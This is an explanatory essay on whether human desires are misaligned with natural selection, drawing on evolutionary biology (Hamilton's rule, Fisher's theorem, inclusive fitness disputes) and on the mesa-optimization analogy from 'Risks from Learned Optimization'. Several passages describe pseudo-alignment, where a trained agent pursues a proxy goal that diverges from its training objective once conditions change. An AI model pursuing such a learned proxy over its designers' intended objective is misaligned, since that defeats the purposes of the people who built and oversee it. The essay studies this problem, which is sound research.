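# Human desires as proxies for evolutionary fitness: are people misaligned with natural selection?

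## What does it mean to say that human desires are misaligned with evolution?

People want sweet food, sex and the good opinion of others. The usual evolutionary explanation is that ancestors with these wants left more descendants, so the wants spread. On this account, each want is a proxy for reproductive success: it used to correlate with leaving descendants but is not the same thing. People can therefore satisfy a want without reproducing more. Couples who use contraception have sex without having children, and a taste for sweet food that once led people to scarce calories now leads many to eat more than is good for them.

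Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, use human evolution as a standard example of a general danger. A process that selects systems by one criterion can produce a system that pursues something else, and the mismatch may stay hidden as long as conditions stay the same. In this example, natural selection is the process, reproductive success is the criterion, and people are the systems that ended up wanting other things. Calling people misaligned in this sense is not a criticism, and it leaves open whether they ought to care about spreading their genes.

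### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of that variation, and some inherited variants cause their bearers to have more offspring than others. Those variants become more common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* defines adaptations as traits that exist today because they helped ancestors solve recurring problems.

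Biologists call success in this process fitness. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons defines it, quoting the biologist Alan Grafen, as "the number of offspring that a given design of animal will on average produce". Fitness in this sense is a property of a design, not of an individual. If lightning kills one identical twin at fifteen and the other has six children, the design they share is still equally fit in both. For the same reason, a single childless person is not evidence that human desires have stopped serving fitness. That evidence has to come from how many children people with those desires have on average.

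An organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives reproduce. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides point out that an inherited feature can spread by making either its bearer or the bearer's kin more likely to reproduce, since kin are more likely than non-relatives to carry the same feature. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives it helps.

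Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says when selection favours a trait that has such effects. As the review *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it, the trait spreads if and only if

*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the cost to the one who helps, *b* is the benefit to the one who receives the help, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half siblings. Suppose an inherited disposition makes people share food with a sibling, and that sharing costs the giver one child on average while the sibling gains three. Between full siblings the sum is ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, and the disposition spreads. Between half siblings it is ¼ × 3 − 1 = −¼, and the disposition dies out. *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, a numerical study of such cases, found that the rule gives exactly the condition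 for a helping gene to enter a population, although close to the threshold a recessive gene may settle into a stable mixture with its selfish rival.

Field biologists have measured these quantities in long-tailed tits, small birds that sometimes help at nests other than their own. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* estimates that helping lowers the helper's survival rate by 0.23. This is a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents", allowing for the young a survivor would probably have produced. A helper also raises the chicks' recruitment rate by 0.062, which adds about 0.29 male recruits in a brood of 8.9 chicks, 53 per cent of them male. Because helpers are related to the brood by only 0.16 on average, those recruits are worth about 0.047 genetic equivalents to the helper. This gain is larger than the loss, so the rule holds.

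The bird doesn't need to want its genes to spread for this arithmetic to hold. Any psychological mechanism that sends enough helpers to the right nests is sufficient. The same is true of people, so a desire can promote fitness for a very long time without being a desire for fitness.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Machine learning has a similar gap between what shapes a system and the goal the system pursues. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. During training, a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes those numbers in small steps that improve the network's score on a task. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

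"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the process that selects among designs the base optimizer, and the criterion it selects by the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a selected system that itself searches for actions that score well on a goal of its own, called its mesa-objective ("mesa" is the proposed opposite of "meta"). A system counts as an optimizer here only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching.

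Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training. Once training is over, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with a toy case. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward, the base objective, is

*O*<sub>base</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

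In these mazes another objective gives exactly the same scores:

*O*<sub>alt</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

However long training goes on, the scores cannot show whether the agent has learned to seek doors or red objects. The difference would show in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If the agent heads for the blue door, it is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different conditions. If it heads for the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agreed on past training data but disagree elsewhere. The pseudo-aligned agent still navigates as skilfully as before, but to the wrong thing. The paper warns that a system's abilities may carry over to new conditions when its objective does not.

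Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, to illustrate the difference between base and mesa-objectives and how the two can come to disagree. The terms line up like this:

| Term | In machine learning | In the evolutionary analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
| Base objective | The training score | Inclusive fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | A trained network that searches | The human brain |
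| Mesa-objective | The goal the network searches by | What people want |
| Past conditions | The training distribution | The ancestral environment |

Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics left by past selection. Human brains also search for ways to achieve goals, which is how people come to do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. But people tend not to explicitly value how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population. So the new behaviour they invent to pursue their own goals can do very badly when measured by genetic fitness. The researchers give the decision not to have children as "a possible example".

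"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges in a footnote that the situation with evolution is more complicated than the paper presents it, and that the comparison probably won't survive intense scrutiny. The paper offers it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An analogy can teach the reader what a mesa-objective is even if its biology is wrong, but an existence proof depends on the biology. It claims that a selection process really did produce an optimizer with a different objective from its own, so it matters a good deal whether selection has an objective and whether brains have a different one.

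Another footnote shows how closely the concept is tied to this one case. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the earlier term "optimization daemons" came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They wanted to replace it, partly because of its anthropomorphic connotations. Because people were discussing the human case before the mesa-optimizer vocabulary existed, the good fit between the two is not independent support for either.

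### Adaptation-executers

The biological half of the argument is older and began as a dispute about method among researchers who studied human behaviour. Around 1990, one camp explained what people do by showing how it raises their fitness in their present circumstances. Robin Dunbar, a member of this camp, suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might follow from a single underlying rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

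Symons objected that this confuses adaptation with adaptiveness. A trait is an adaptation if selection built it because of what it did in the past, whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation in this sense. His example was the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women had started smoking recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. Smoking damaged their health, and heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods. Someone who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to find a hidden benefit. Symons saw no need for one, since no theory had given a reason to expect smoking to be adaptive.

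Tooby and Cosmides (1990) took the same side in *The Past Explains the Present* and came close to the later phrase when they wrote that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". One of their examples is a mechanism that, they argue, dampens people's sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in early childhood. Among foraging ancestors, those people were mostly siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and the children grew up without sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. If Tooby and Cosmides are right about the mechanism, it worked in the kibbutz as it always had, but the people it led the children to avoid were no longer relatives.

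The famous sentence appeared two years later in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Selection cannot adjust what a person does in a particular situation. It built mechanisms in the past, and those mechanisms produce behaviour now. Some of them probably do work by seeking goals, but these are immediate goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* holds that surely none of the mechanisms represents maximizing fitness as a goal. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, it is therefore better to ask what salt preference she inherited, and how that preference fitted the need for salt and the chances of getting it in the Pleistocene, than to ask how salting her eggs raises her fitness.

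In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the risks of advanced AI, used the phrase as the title of an essay and popularized it on the forum LessWrong. A reference page there, *adaptation executors*, gives the example that people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, as they would if taste buds adjusted to maximize fitness.

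In a stable environment, it is reasonable to say that organisms maximize fitness by executing adaptations, much as a pocket calculator adds numbers by executing instructions. Describing organisms as fitness maximizers then predicts the same behaviour as describing them as adaptation executers. The two descriptions can predict different behaviour when conditions change, as in the lettuce example. One can still insist that the cheeseburger eater is maximizing fitness as best he can with out-of-date expectations, but an account that flexible would fit almost anything he did.

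By 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could draw on a familiar idea, which they made more precise. Tooby and Cosmides describe a large collection of mechanisms, only some of which seek goals, while Hubinger and colleagues write of "the objective function stored in the human brain", in the singular. An adaptation-executer need not be a mesa-optimizer, so the 1992 sentence does not imply the 2019 claim.

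Later accounts have tended to drop the caveats. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada 2026), a set of lecture notes that expressly disclaims originality, introduces mesa-optimizers with "A famous example is ourselves". According to the notes, evolution optimized humans for leaving more offspring, but humans act on objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. These objectives agreed with leaving offspring in the environment where humans evolved, "but they no longer do". The notes cite contraception and the taste for sweet food as evidence. The passage is reasonable for physics teaching and a good gauge of received opinion, but it omits the warning that the analogy might not support strong conclusions.

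### Three claims in one

To say that human desires are misaligned with evolution is to make several claims at once, and they can fail separately.

Saying that human desires are misaligned with evolution presupposes that evolution has an objective. Tooby and Cosmides warned against this way of talking in 1990. They argued that feedback in evolution superficially resembles goal-seeking, which leads people to treat evolution's "goal" as real and then as the organism's own. If selection is only a causal process with a certain tendency, "evolution's objective" may be a figure of speech, in which case desires cannot literally be misaligned with it.

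If selection does have something close enough to an objective, human desires might depart from it for different reasons. The environment may have changed so that what people want no longer leads to descendants, or people may have found better ways to get what they always wanted. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish types of pseudo-alignment roughly along these lines, and Hanada's two examples may belong to different types. How far desires and fitness have separated is an empirical question, and the claim that they no longer match is a strong one given that there are eight billion people.

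Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base part of their 2025 book's case for alarm about AI on the human example. How well the example supports that case depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant respects. A reader could accept that people are misaligned with evolution and deny that trained networks will be misaligned too. Trained networks could also be misaligned even if the evolutionary story is entirely wrong, since the agent in the maze may still go for the red objects.

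## Does natural selection have an objective?

In the maze example, a programmer writes down the base objective before training starts, and a computer scores the agent by it. Natural selection has no written formula and no step that calculates a score. Organisms live, breed and die, and some inherited variants become more common as a result. To say that this process has an objective, one has to find something in it that serves the same function as the programmer's formula. The obvious candidate is a quantity that selection always increases. Population geneticists found one, but it increases in a weaker sense than people often suppose.

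### Price's equation and Fisher's theorem

The simplest route to that quantity starts from an equation by George Price, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be an individual's value for the trait, say its height, and let Δ*z* be the difference between its offspring's average height and its own. Let *w* be its relative fitness, meaning its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so that the average *w* is 1. A parent with a relative fitness of 2 counts twice in the next generation's average. That average is therefore E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), where E stands for the average over all parents. Subtracting the present average, E(*z*), leaves

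change in average *z* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first term, the covariance of fitness and height, is the part due to selection. It is positive if taller individuals tend to leave more descendants. The second term covers differences between parents and offspring that arise in transmission, for example through mutation. The equation holds for any two populations linked by descent and assumes no particular biology. Because it only accounts for change, it cannot predict which traits will spread.

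Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses the equation to derive the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics. The derivation keeps only the selection term and replaces the trait with *g*, its heritable part. The change due to natural selection is then cov(*w*, *g*). This equals *β* × var(*g*), where var(*g*) is the variance of *g* and *β* is the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against *g*. Now let the trait be fitness itself. Fitness is the sum of a heritable part and an environmental part, so one extra unit of the heritable part goes with one extra unit of fitness, and the slope is 1. What remains is

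change in average fitness due to natural selection = var(*g*)

A variance is never negative, so natural selection by itself never pushes average fitness down.

Fisher believed that this result stood comparison with the second law of thermodynamics, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. For decades biologists took it to mean that the average fitness of a population always rises. Then simple models showed average fitness falling, and many biologists concluded that the theorem was wrong. Price later established that Fisher's mathematics was sound but that it described only part of the change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* writes the whole change as

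Δ*w̄* = *b* · Δ*p* + *p*′ · Δ*b*

Here *w̄* is average fitness, *p* is the gene frequencies, *p*′ is their frequencies in the next generation, and *b* is each gene's effect on fitness. Fisher's theorem is about the first term, in which the frequencies change and the effects stay the same. The second term is the change in the effects. A gene that was useful last year may be less useful now because its surroundings, including other organisms, have changed.

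Gardner illustrates the difference with selfishness. If selfish individuals always do better than their unselfish neighbours, selection makes selfishness more common, which directly raises average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, which lowers everyone's fitness, and this loss can exceed the gain. Fisher similarly supposed, in a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, that improvement by selection and deterioration of the environment would roughly cancel. He thought evolution in other species was probably a more important cause of this deterioration than changes in climate.

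Most mathematical population geneticists now accept the theorem as true but doubt that it has any biological significance, because it leaves out the second term. Gardner replies that this omission makes the theorem useful. Someone who knew only that unselfish populations are fitter would wrongly predict that unselfishness will spread, whereas asking what raises an individual's fitness relative to its neighbours gives the right direction. This seems a good answer, but it defends a modest claim. The theorem shows that selection always pushes in a particular direction, without showing that populations become fitter as a result.

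### Organisms that look like maximizers

The biologist Alan Grafen has argued for a bolder conclusion, that organisms behave as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness (Levin and Grafen 2019, *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*). The words "as if" are essential because the claim is about what an organism's design appears to be for, and it would be just as true of an organism with no desires, such as a plant.

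The argument is simplest where relatives do not interact. There, a heritable trait correlates with high fitness because it raises its bearer's fitness. Selection favours such traits, so over time organisms come to look as if they were designed for high fitness. This reasoning can fail when relatives interact, because a trait can then correlate with high fitness without raising its bearer's fitness. For example, a bird that carries a gene for helping may raise many chicks because its siblings also carry the gene and help it, even though its own helping reduces the number it raises.

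Inclusive fitness deals with this problem. Hamilton's definition takes an individual's own offspring, removes the effects of other individuals' help or harm, and adds the individual's effects on its relatives, so the total depends only on what the individual does. Gardner shows that a version of Fisher's theorem holds for inclusive fitness, with the change in its average due to natural selection equal to its genetic variance.

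The step that removes other individuals' effects is easy to forget, and skipping it can reverse the prediction. Suppose that a helper gives up one offspring and that its full siblings gain 1.5 in total. Because full siblings have a relatedness of ½, their gain is worth ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 to the helper. This is less than the one offspring it gave up, so the helping gene declines. But the helper's siblings tend to carry the gene too, so the helper also receives help worth 0.75 on average. Someone who counts both the help given and the help received gets 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and wrongly predicts that the gene will spread.

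In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) criticize a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", for this double counting. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues proposed the measure because they thought the removal step in Hamilton's definition discarded too much. Fromhage and Michael Jennions recognize the double counting and offer a correction. Wild and West argue that the corrected measure gives right answers only where two errors cancel. They also argue that Fromhage and colleagues misread Hamilton's definition, which removes what is peculiar to an individual's own social surroundings and keeps what is average for the population.

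Wild and West also state two conditions that a quantity must meet before selection can lead organisms to maximize it. The organism must control the quantity, and selection must favour genes that increase it. An organism's actual number of offspring predicts changes in gene frequency in a wide range of models, but it fails the first condition because it depends partly on how the organism's neighbours behave. Inclusive fitness is defined so that it meets the first condition, but it meets the second only under some assumptions.

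The main assumption is additivity, which means that the effects of different social actions simply add up. This can fail in hunting, where two hunters together may catch more than twice what one catches alone. Wild and West describe a game of this type. A cooperator loses an amount of fitness *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*, and if both cooperate, each receives an extra amount *d*. Suppose *c* is 1, *d* is 3, and unrelated players meet at random. A cooperator loses 1 but gains an extra 3 whenever its partner also cooperates, so cooperators do better than non-cooperators only when more than a third of the population cooperates. The simple form of Hamilton's rule, with a relatedness of zero, gives −1 at every frequency, so it wrongly predicts that cooperation will decline even when cooperators are common.

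Inclusive fitness also has no clear definition in this game, because neither hunter alone is responsible for the extra 3. One option is to credit each hunter with half of it. In a fully mixed population, Wild and West's formula then compares half of *d*, which is 1.5, with the 1 that a cooperator gives up, and correctly implies that cooperation will be more common over the long run. But the formula assumes weak selection, that is, that the variants differ only slightly in their effects on fitness.

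### How far the maximizing view holds

Disagreement over these assumptions became a public dispute in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. According to *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019), 137 biologists signed one of the replies. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), Allen, Nowak and Wilson then addressed the most general version of the theory, which obtains costs and benefits by fitting a straight line to fitness data, a procedure that works with any data.

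Allen and colleagues concluded that evolution does not in general maximize inclusive fitness "or any other quantity". *Nowak and Wilson are at it again!* (2013), a hostile blog post that quotes the sentence, objects that one can model any dynamical system as an optimizer. That may be so, but if every process maximizes something under some description, we learn nothing about organisms from the claim that evolution does.

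The two sides are now closer than their tone suggests. Levin and Grafen accept the critics' point that inclusive fitness is not well defined in a fully general model, but defend it as an approximation that biologists can test in the field without knowing a trait's genetics. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens had asked whether evolved organisms would look like rational agents maximizing some quantity. In a game without additivity, they did not find that this quantity was inclusive fitness. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* argues that maximization does occur in models of this kind if an organism can mix its behaviours, for example by cooperating with some probability.

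Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, reach a similar position from the critics' side. They find that individuals cannot in general be treated as separate maximizers of their own inclusive fitness, although under weak selection they can be, as a first-order approximation, if everyone else also behaves in a fitness-maximizing way. The journal version, Lehmann and Rousset (2020), adds a long-term perspective based on "invasion fitness", the rate at which a new mutant allele multiplies while it is still rare. On this view, an organism is adapted when no available mutant could invade.

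*The inclusive fitness controversy* gives a reason to think the approximation is good for complex adaptations, where people are most inclined to ask what a design is for. Hamilton believed, on independent grounds, that selection builds these adaptations out of many changes of small effect. If he was right, selection in these cases is weak, which is when the approximation works well. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness "to a first approximation", and as a description of how organisms turn out, that is close to what the specialists now defend.

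The approximation also treats an organism as a single agent, although its genes can have conflicting interests. An allele normally reaches half of its carrier's offspring, but a gene drive is a stretch of DNA that reaches more than half. Suppose an individual without the drive has ten offspring, so each of its alleles reaches five. A carrier of the drive has only eight, but the drive reaches 90 per cent of them, or 7.2 on average. The drive therefore spreads even though it lowers the fitness of its carriers. Other genes in the same body reach fewer offspring as a result, so selection favours any that can suppress the drive. Levin and Grafen use the biologist Egbert Leigh's phrase "parliament of the genes" for the tendency of the majority of genes to suppress such drives. Where this suppression succeeds, "the organism's interest" is a sensible shorthand for the interest that most of its genes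 share.

### Does selection aim at fitness or at traits?

Even if organisms look like fitness maximizers, fitness may not be what selection selects for. Kaj Sotala argues this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay against the usual alignment analogy. The essay begins with cases in which selection leaves a whole population worse off, two of them from an evolution textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick.

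In one example, some bushes in a population of fruit bushes evolve a trunk. The trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, but it shades the neighbours, and the tree gets the water and nutrients that the weakened neighbours no longer use. Trees therefore have an advantage while they are rare. When every plant is a tree, they all put energy into a trunk and stand in shade, so the population produces less fruit than the bushes did.

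Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the value of a trait depends on how many others have it. The textbook's other case is a cycle. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill competitors that have neither, so they take over. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When no bacteria make the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, and selection removes it. The population can then be taken over again by any strain that makes both.

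Sotala concludes that selection has no constant target, since it favours the toxin at one time and its absence at another. To show what fitness measures in such cases, he imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. A single gene with two alleles, B1 for light and B2 for dark, controls their colour. Among 100 moths, 36 are B1B1, 48 are B1B2 and 16 are B2B2. That makes 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2, so the frequency of B1 is 0.6.

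The breeder lets every B1B1 moth breed, along with the three-quarters of the B1B2 moths and half of the B2B2 moths that look light enough. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 gametes, the cells that carry one allele each into the next generation:

| Genotype | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 gametes | B2 gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
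| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The frequency of B1 is now 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.675. The 120 copies of B1 became 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the 80 copies of B2 became 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

These numbers fit the theorems. The covariance between a moth's relative fitness and its share of B1 alleles is 0.075, which equals the change in the allele's frequency. The breeder accepts 80 per cent of the first generation and would accept 83.75 per cent of the next by the same standards, so average fitness rises, as Fisher's theorem requires. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths' fitness, because the breeder wanted light moths. The gap between 45 and 32.5 measures how strongly the breeder's choices favoured one allele over the other.

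Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds. In clean English woodland they ate the more visible dark moths, and when soot blackened the trees around industrial cities they ate the light ones. The equations are the same in either case, so by his reasoning selection was optimizing first for light wings and then for dark ones. He doesn't count fitness as the target, because whatever selection favours has the highest fitness by definition.

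A commenter on the essay accepts the point about the breeder but denies that the birds are equivalent. The breeder could have picked the preferred colour at random, and that choice would have determined fitness. In the wild, nothing chooses the colour first. The environment changes, and the colour that helps moths survive and reproduce there spreads. Survival and reproduction therefore explain why dark wings replaced light ones and why light wings came back, whereas a list of favoured traits only records these changes.

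This reply seems right, and the charge of circularity doesn't defeat it. The definition of fitness that Symons took from Grafen concerns what a design will produce on average. It would be circular if it concerned only the number of offspring an organism turned out to have, but one can often judge the average beforehand. Someone who knew how birds hunt and what colour the trees were could have predicted which moths would spread before counting any. Gardner points out that much of behavioural biology works like this. Researchers calculate what an organism would do if it were maximizing fitness and compare that with what it does. A large discrepancy usually means they have missed something about its biology.

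Both sides also appeal to machine learning. Sotala contrasts evolution with training a network to classify pictures, where the criterion stays the same throughout. The commenter instead compares evolution to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the outcomes of its actions, and especially to the kind in which several agents learn by competing against one another. There, the tactics that training favours can change even though the reward for winning stays the same. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, may learn a tactic early on because it beats weak opponents, then drop it once its opponents have learned the defence.

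Sotala answers that the bacteria are different because selection first favours making the toxin and later favours the opposite, as though AlphaGo were rewarded at first for winning and later for losing. But making the toxin is like a tactic in Go, while leaving more descendants than one's competitors is like winning. A tactic can go from good to bad while the rules stay the same. Sotala's point about minds is stronger. Every reward AlphaGo receives concerns winning, whereas selection gave people many separate motivations, some closely tied to having surviving children and others only loosely. This is a real difference in how selection shaped the mesa-objective, but it doesn't settle whether there was a base objective.

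### Relative frequency and total numbers

Even if survival and reproduction are the criterion, it matters how they are counted. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* takes evolution's objective to be something like the total number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure humans are a success. Critics in the comments reply that selection promotes genes whose relative frequency increases, whatever happens to the total. A commenter called TekhneMakre gives an example in which the two measures lead to different results.

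Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of it makes all members of the species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but every copy of it makes all members reproduce slightly more. A takes over, even if this drives the species extinct, and B is lost. The reverse would happen if selection favoured total numbers.

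An invented example shows why. Suppose a species reproduces by cloning, and let *p* be the share of the population that carries gene A. Each non-carrier leaves 1.2 − 0.4*p* surviving offspring, and each carrier always leaves 10 per cent more than that. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10 per cent every generation, whatever the size of the population. When half the population carries A, the average is 1.05 offspring and the population is still growing. When about 65 per cent carry it, growth stops. When everyone carries it, each individual leaves 0.88 offspring and the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation. Selection cannot reverse this, because no non-carriers remain.

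Fisher's theorem holds throughout the decline in average fitness. When half the population carries A, its spread over the next generation would raise average fitness by 0.0024 if nothing else changed. This increase is Fisher's term, and it is positive, as it has to be. But the harm from the additional copies lowers average fitness by 0.0100, so it falls from 1.050 to 1.042.

TekhneMakre adds that the result depends on the species living in a niche of fixed capacity, and that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a population has room to grow. The example above doesn't depend on fixed capacity, since A spreads while the population is still growing. But it does depend on the harm falling equally on carriers and non-carriers. If carriers mostly harmed other carriers, for instance because the two lived in separate groups, the gene could fail to spread.

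Cannell's defence builds on this possibility. Groups and species also multiply or die out, and selection among them can work against genes like A. He mentions organisms' defences against transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome at the organism's expense. Another commenter objects that relative frequency gives absurd results as a measure of success, because a gene that rose to 100 per cent while cutting the population from a million to ten would get the highest possible score.

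The score is strange only to someone who expects selection to avoid extinction, and the process has no foresight. Both sides agree that selection among species occurs, but that more selection happens within species. One critic warns that if we define a search process's objective as whatever it happened to produce, misalignment becomes impossible by definition. The objective has to be specified independently of the result before the two can be compared. The gene A example meets this requirement, since its objective can be used to predict which gene will win before the results are known.

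### What counts as a copy of a gene

A gene's relative frequency depends on which of two meanings of "gene" is used. A molecular gene is a sequence of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is anything parents pass to offspring that affects the offspring's traits. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay critical of the alignment analogy, argues that only Mendelian genes matter for selection, and it criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for writing in their book as if molecular genes did.

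The essay uses extra DNA to test what selection favours. Many animals could copy their genome a few more times in every cell with almost no extra burden, but their bodies aren't full of spare copies, as they should be if selection favoured making more DNA molecules. Human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. Spare copies that never reach a new individual add nothing to later generations, so selection doesn't favour making them. It favours traits that lead to more new individuals with the same trait. The essay acknowledges that transposons and viruses are harder to classify, because they copy themselves as molecules and also pass from one generation to the next.

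The Mendelian reading answers one bad argument for misalignment, that people don't care about DNA molecules, because it gives no reason to expect them to. The essay also claims that wanting to pass on some of one's traits is precisely wanting to propagate one's genes, but this is true only of traits that children inherit biologically. A mother who teaches her son the violin passes on a trait without changing the frequency of any allele. Someone who wants the world to contain many people like herself may not care whether their traits come from her alleles or a stranger's.

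The history of life can't fully settle what the copies are. In the debate under Cannell's post, one participant notes that evolution so far looks just as it would if its objective were copies in DNA, copies in any molecule that works like DNA, or copies in any medium, including a computer simulation. The three have always coincided, as doors and red objects did in the maze. Cannell thinks the information is obviously what matters. The choice would start to matter only if the descendants of DNA-based organisms stopped using DNA.

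### Candidate objectives

Natural selection doesn't have an objective in the way the maze agent's programmer does, because nothing in it represents a goal or computes a score. But it consistently favors heritable variants that out-reproduce their rivals, and we can specify this direction without looking at the outcome. Comparing it to a base objective therefore has a definite meaning, though that meaning depends on which quantity we pick.

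Relative frequency describes the process best, but it is awkward as a standard for a whole species. Frequencies always add up to 100 per cent, so one allele can gain only if another loses. If every person on Earth had twice as many children, no allele would become relatively more common, and humanity as a whole would be no better aligned with this objective than before. The standard applies to a person, or to an inherited disposition compared with its alternatives. Population size has the opposite limitation, because one person's choices hardly affect it. Someone who says that humans are misaligned with evolution and someone who points to eight billion people in reply may be using different rows of this table:

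| Candidate objective | How well it describes selection | What misalignment would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relative allele frequency | Gives the direction in which selection pushes, including for gene drives and gene A | A person's desires lead to choices that leave their alleles less common in later generations than other available choices would have |
| Inclusive fitness of individuals | A good approximation to what organisms appear designed for when selection is weak and effects add up | A person does less for their own reproduction and that of relatives, weighted by relatedness, than they could |
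| Population size | Poor, since selection can favour traits that shrink a population | What people want causes the species to dwindle or die out, whatever any one person does |
| The traits under selection | Accurate for one place and time, but the list changes and does not explain why those traits won | People stop having or acting on the motivations that selection favoured, such as caring for their children |

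## Why would selection build desires for food, sex and status instead of a desire for fitness?

If selection favours whatever out-reproduces its rivals, the obvious design seems to be an animal that wants to out-reproduce its rivals and works out how. Such an animal would eat when eating helped it reproduce and lose interest in sugar when sugar did harm. In economics, a person's utility function describes how much they value each outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people get utility from anything other than successful descendants, since those are what counts in evolution.

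Most answers concern information. A desire for fitness would do an animal little good if it could not tell which of its actions increase its fitness.

### Working out what promotes fitness

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human who is aligned with evolution and cares directly about spreading their genes. This person would have to work out that eating, cooperating with others and avoiding injury promote genetic fitness in the long run. In their extreme case, a child would learn not to stub its toe only by realizing that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

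Because injuries hurt, people don't have to work out how an injury would affect their fitness. Ancestors who disliked being injured left more descendants, who inherited the dislike. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. Selection (the base optimizer) builds in goals that correlate with fitness, so the person (the mesa-optimizer) can concentrate on reaching them. A hungry forager can think about where the deer are without first working out that eating improves fitness.

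Pre-computation works only if the link between the proxy and the base objective is fairly stable, but a proxy that sometimes misleads may still do better overall if it frees enough effort for planning. Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, make the same point about traits in general. A trait that regularly produces bad choices in some circumstances can still spread if it helps often enough, and by enough, to be beneficial on balance. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to be greater in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies are available.

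Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that no amount of general reasoning, however fast, would let a person work out which actions promote fitness, because an action's effects on fitness appear over generations, long after the person has to act. People can be wary of snakes without having been bitten, and find sex with a sibling distasteful without having studied inbreeding. A person who started without such dispositions would have no way to acquire them in time.

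Their main example is Hamilton's rule. When a woman sees her brother, she can't tell from what she perceives how much to help him, and she can't tell from what happens afterwards whether she helped too much or too little. Her family would be poor teachers, because their genetic interests differ from hers. Suppose that helping costs her one child. By Hamilton's rule, she should help her full brother only if he gains more than two children. But selection will have favoured mothers who encourage her to help whenever he gains more than one, and brothers who encourage it whenever they gain more than half.

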